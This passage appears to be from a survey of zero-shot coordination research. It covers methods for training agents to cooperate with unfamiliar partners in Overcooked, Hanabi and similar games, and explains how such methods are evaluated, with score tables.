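The last figure holds only if the copier follows its partner to a lever it never saw anyone pull during training, which a trained network may not do. Copying works very well when the partner never adapts but very badly when the partner also copies.

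### Making partners that differ enough

Training with more random seeds can produce many partners that behave similarly. Researchers have therefore rewarded practice partners for behaving differently from one another (maximum entropy population training) or trained a network to generate new kinds of partner (GAMMA).

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, make partners differ by penalising them for getting close to certain states. A cook that loses points near one counter, for example, has to find another route to the pot. At each step, the partner's reward is

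r − α Σ 1/(d(s, s̃) + ε),

where r is the ordinary reward, α sets the size of the penalty, d(s, s̃) is the distance between the current state s and a blocked state s̃, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The sum covers all the blocked states. The partner knows which states these are. The agent in training does not, and it earns only the ordinary reward. It practises half the time with copies of itself and half the time with blocked partners.

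Blocking a state that the task requires, such as picking up a plate, would make a partner useless. The program therefore estimates how much blocking each state would lower the partner's expected score, ΔV, and chooses which states to block with probability proportional to exp(−βΔV). It raises β from 0 to 1 during training, so early on it chooses almost evenly among states. By the end, a state is only 14% as likely to be chosen if blocking it lowers the expected score by 2 points as it would be if blocking it had no effect on the score.

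In one test, four agents start in the same square of a grid and must each reach a different one of four destinations. They can do this in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own partners and 77 with agents from other training runs. Fictitious co-play agents scored 987 and 236, and state-blocking agents scored 982 and 957.

Kang and colleagues also compared methods in Overcooked. Each cell gives the self-play score first, then the cross-play score.

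| Training method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 158 / 32 | 287 / 41 | 200 / 10 | 500 / 499 |
| Fictitious co-play | 103 / 107 | 159 / 166 | 128 / 140 | 498 / 479 |
| Maximum entropy population | 87 / 83 | 142 / 143 | 38 / 43 | 40 / 64 |
| GAMMA | 66 / 74 | 143 / 142 | 108 / 129 | 240 / 240 |
| Cross-environment cooperation | 82 / 52 | 203 / 175 | 112 / 81 | 283 / 251 |
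| State blocking | 246 / 168 | 333 / 316 | 193 / 160 | 500 / 493 |

State blocking has a large lead in cross-play in two of these kitchens, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage. Kang and colleagues tuned its settings for each kitchen, and their version of fictitious co-play used 10 training runs instead of the original 32. Stronger evidence comes from 40 people who played with seven kinds of agent without knowing which was which. State-blocking agents scored highest with them in all five kitchens and collided with them least.

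*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) varies the kitchen instead of the partner. Agents train only by self-play, but across many layouts, so habits that suit only one kitchen are of little use. The resulting agents cooperated with people and with unfamiliar AI partners, even in kitchens they had never seen. Gessler and colleagues similarly found that widening the range of starting situations was enough to raise cross-play scores in Overcooked. The method's modest scores in the table come from a single agent that had to learn all the layouts, whereas the state-blocking agents trained separately for each kitchen.

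### Working out which partner one has met

An agent that practises with many partners may learn behaviour that is tolerable with all of them but not ideal with any. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a signalling game. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and Bob guesses the number. A correct guess earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and either player can end the round for 0. Bob learns the true number after each round, so he could gradually work out which of 24 possible codes Alice is using. But as the number of Alices in training grew, a single Bob trained with all of them increasingly played in one fixed way.

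Ni and colleagues train several specialists instead:

1. Measure how similar the practice teams are by exchanging their members, and put similar teams in the same group.
2. Train one specialist as a best response to each group.
3. Train a network for each group to predict a member's next task, such as fetching an onion, and train a general network on all the groups.
4. During play, use the specialist for the group whose network agrees best with the general one, and check again at every step.

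This agent did at least as well as a single best-response agent in six of seven Overcooked kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. More practice partners helped both kinds of agent, but helped the specialists more.

The specialists still assume that the partner has a fixed way of playing. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) also prepare an agent for partners that adapt. They compare the problem to that of two strangers who each speak several languages and must find the best one they share. Their agent practises with partners that stick to one convention and with followers that can each adapt to only some conventions. It learns to try the most valuable convention first and to give way if the partner doesn't follow.

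Sriraman and colleagues measure efficiency, the agent's score as a percentage of the best score anyone could get with the same partner. If a partner can follow conventions worth 4 and 7 but not one worth 10, the agent should aim for 7. The table shows results from games where some conventions are worth more than others.

| Game and agent | With fixed partners | With followers | With a copy of itself |
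|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated matching, single best response | 47.8% | 65.4% | 70.6% |
| Repeated matching, ConventionPlay | 59.7% | 75.2% | 60.4% |
| Meeting at a landmark, single best response | 92.6% | 78.5% | 59.1% |
| Meeting at a landmark, ConventionPlay | 96.1% | 88.8% | 65.4% |

ConventionPlay did better than the single best response with both fixed partners and followers, but made little difference when all conventions were worth the same. In the matching game, its copies did worse together than two ordinary best-response agents, possibly because both tried to lead, so an agent that is good at steering others isn't necessarily good at coordinating with an equal. A version of Cui and colleagues' k-level method reached 91.7% with its own copies in that game, but did worst of all the methods with fixed partners and followers.

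Language-model agents can fail in another way, by noticing that a partner has changed tasks and carrying on with their old plan anyway. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, add a small Bayesian program that tells the language model when to reconsider. It updates the probability b(ψ) that the partner is carrying out task ψ by

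b(ψ) ∝ b₀(ψ) × Πₗ π(aₗ | ψ),

where b₀ is the earlier probability and π(aₗ | ψ) is the chance that someone doing that task would make the observed move aₗ.

Suppose the partner has finished seven chopping tasks, one plating task and no washing tasks. The program adds 1 to each count, which gives probabilities of 73%, 18% and 9%. The partner then makes a move that has an 80% probability if the partner is plating and a 5% probability if it is chopping or washing. This raises the probability of plating to 78% and lowers the probability of chopping to 20%. The program also checks how well its previous estimate predicted the move. If the estimate was stable and confident but made the move very unlikely, the program interrupts the language model and asks it for a new plan.

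In an open kitchen, Goel and colleagues' agent correctly identified its partner's task 79% of the time, about as often as a similar agent without the interruptions (78%). But even when it had identified the task correctly, the agent without interruptions chose or continued an unhelpful task 41% of the time, compared with 20% for Goel and colleagues' agent. With partners that preferred plating and washing, their agent earned 1,533 points and replanned twice per game. An agent that replanned every ten steps earned about as much, 1,490 points, but replanned 43 times.

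Agents trained specifically for these kitchens still did better in seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner type, sometimes by a wide margin. The new agent barely scored in the kitchen where the cooks depend on each other most. The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

All these methods require the agent to see what its partner is doing. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) present an agent that can play when its partner walks out of view. It separately estimates where the partner is and what the partner will do next. With 12 new partners in a cooking game, it scored an average of 249 in an open kitchen, compared with 166 for the next-best method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were 126 and 77. In a kitchen where the cooks had to pass things to each other, its lead of 25.4 to 24.0 was within the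 margin of error.

### Testing step by step

A careful test of a training method goes from similar partners to very different ones:

1. Train several agents with the method, changing only the random seed.
2. Pair every agent with every other in both positions, and enter the average scores in a matrix.
3. Compare the diagonal, where agents play with their own training partners, with the rest.
4. Pair the agents with partners trained by other methods.
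5. Test the agents with people.

Suppose four training runs, A to D, give the following scores. The row is the first player's run, and the column is the second player's.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 90 | 80 |
| D | 20 | 10 | 70 | 90 |

The diagonal averages 95 and the other twelve cells average about 38, so the agents lose more than half their score when they play with partners from other runs. A and B average 85 together and C and D average 75, but pairs from different groups average only 17.5, which suggests that the runs have settled on two incompatible conventions.

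Ni and colleagues' similarity measure gives the same groups. It is two teams' combined score after they exchange members, divided by their combined score before. For A and B, this is (90 + 80)/(100 + 100) = 0.85. For A and C, it is (20 + 10)/(100 + 90), or about 0.16.

The gap between the diagonal and the other scores can't be the only measure of success. In Kang and colleagues' experiment on Forced Coordination, maximum entropy training had a gap of only 5 points, but its agents scored about 40 with everyone. State blocking had a gap of 33 points but scored 160 with strangers, so it is a much better choice.

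The number of training runs also matters more than the number of games. Playing more games makes the score in each cell more precise, but it can't reveal a convention that none of the runs learned. If each run is equally likely to learn either of two conventions, four runs will all learn the same one in one test out of eight, and the method will look perfectly reliable. With ten runs, this happens in one test out of 512.

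### Results that mislead

Agents that differ only in their random seed have the same code, network design and training settings, so they may work well together because of similarities that a real stranger would lack. For example, Hu and colleagues' self-play bot for Hanabi did far worse with people than with agents that had a different seed. Wolski and colleagues' reassuring result for other-play in Yokai may not hold for other methods or games.

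Partners from outside the training set may still resemble the ones in it. Ni and colleagues trained their practice partners and test partners with the same basic algorithm and the same kind of randomly altered rewards. An agent may do well with such test partners and still be unprepared for people.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, therefore generate test partners separately. They give each partner extra rewards or penalties for particular events, such as picking up a plate, while keeping the ordinary reward so that it still cooperates. They also train a best response to each partner and select the partners whose best responses differ most. Two partners can behave very differently and still have the same best response, so a test of such partners would be less varied than it looks.

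An agent's score with each partner is then divided by the score of that partner's best response. Suppose the best possible scores with two partners are 100 and 20. An agent that scores 90 and 18 has a ratio of 0.9 with both, while one that scores 100 and 8 has ratios of 1 and 0.4. Both agents average 54 points, but the second is failing with one partner.

To check the test partners, Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods by their results with people and compared this ranking with the rankings from three kinds of artificial partner. They measured agreement with a correlation, where 1 means that the rankings are identical.

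| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Partners generated by ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Programs that imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In Counter Circuit, the method that did best with people came fourth with self-play partners. The comparison is small, but it is a good reason not to choose a method by its results with self-play partners alone. Wang and colleagues also found that all the methods fell further short of the best possible score with skilled partners than with moderately skilled ones. Larger sets of practice partners did little to fix this, probably because they contained too few kinds of expert.

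Some games barely test coordination. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, ordinary self-play agents scored 500 with their own partners and 499 with strangers, so no method could have improved on them by much. Wang and colleagues also found that this kitchen and Forced Coordination hardly distinguished between methods. Yet self-play agents in Kang and colleagues' experiment dropped from 200 to 10 in Forced Coordination, so a kitchen's difficulty also depends on the partners and on how the agents trained. Researchers can check for this by first testing ordinary self-play agents with the test partners. If those agents already do well, researchers can't use the game to show that a new method is better.

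### Human-like partners and people

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* offers a common test for Hanabi, in which trained agents stand in for human partners. These stand-ins were first trained on more than 147,000 games people played on an online site. Researchers can train their own agents on a public set of 3,079 games. They must register an experiment before testing it, and they get a single run of 1,000 games with the stand-ins, which stay on the organisers' server. These limits make it hard to tune an agent to the test.

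These are the average scores, with medians in brackets, that the organisers published in June 2025.

| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.0 (22) | Not tested |
| Best response to an imitator of people | 19.4 (20) | 11.9 (12) |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.0 (16) | 11.6 (6) |
| Other-play | 13.9 (19) | 12.9 (18) |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the players' conventions | 9.9 (0) | 14.6 (18) |
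| Imitation of people alone | 2.1 (0) | 3.3 (0) |
| The stand-ins with each other | 22.8 (23) | 20.9 (21) |

The averages are often well below the medians because a team that makes three mistakes scores zero. Other-play's median score in two-player games was quite good, for example, but it scored zero in many of them. Fictitious co-play did poorly even with 144 practice partners, as Strouse and colleagues had feared for complex games.

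The best two-player method used no human data. However, a best response to an imitator trained on the full collection of games scored 22.6, so human data can help if there is enough of it. The methods could not make good use of the small public set. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games and is now an old model. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 have since done much better with a different bot that follows human conventions, so the table probably understates what language models can do.

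The stand-ins give hints about as often as people do, and in two-player games their first choice matches the human player's move 63% of the time. But the organisers had not yet tested them in games with people, so a high score with them is only indirect evidence that an agent would be a good partner for a person.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes a direct test in which two AI agents played Hanabi with a wide range of people under random usernames. The agents paused before each move so that their speed wouldn't give them away. Overall, both did better than human experts with more than 500 hours of experience who were also playing with strangers. The experts did clearly better than the agents when their partner was another expert, although there were few games of each kind. Advanced players rarely practise single games with strangers, because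 they mostly play with people they know and improve their strategies together after each game.
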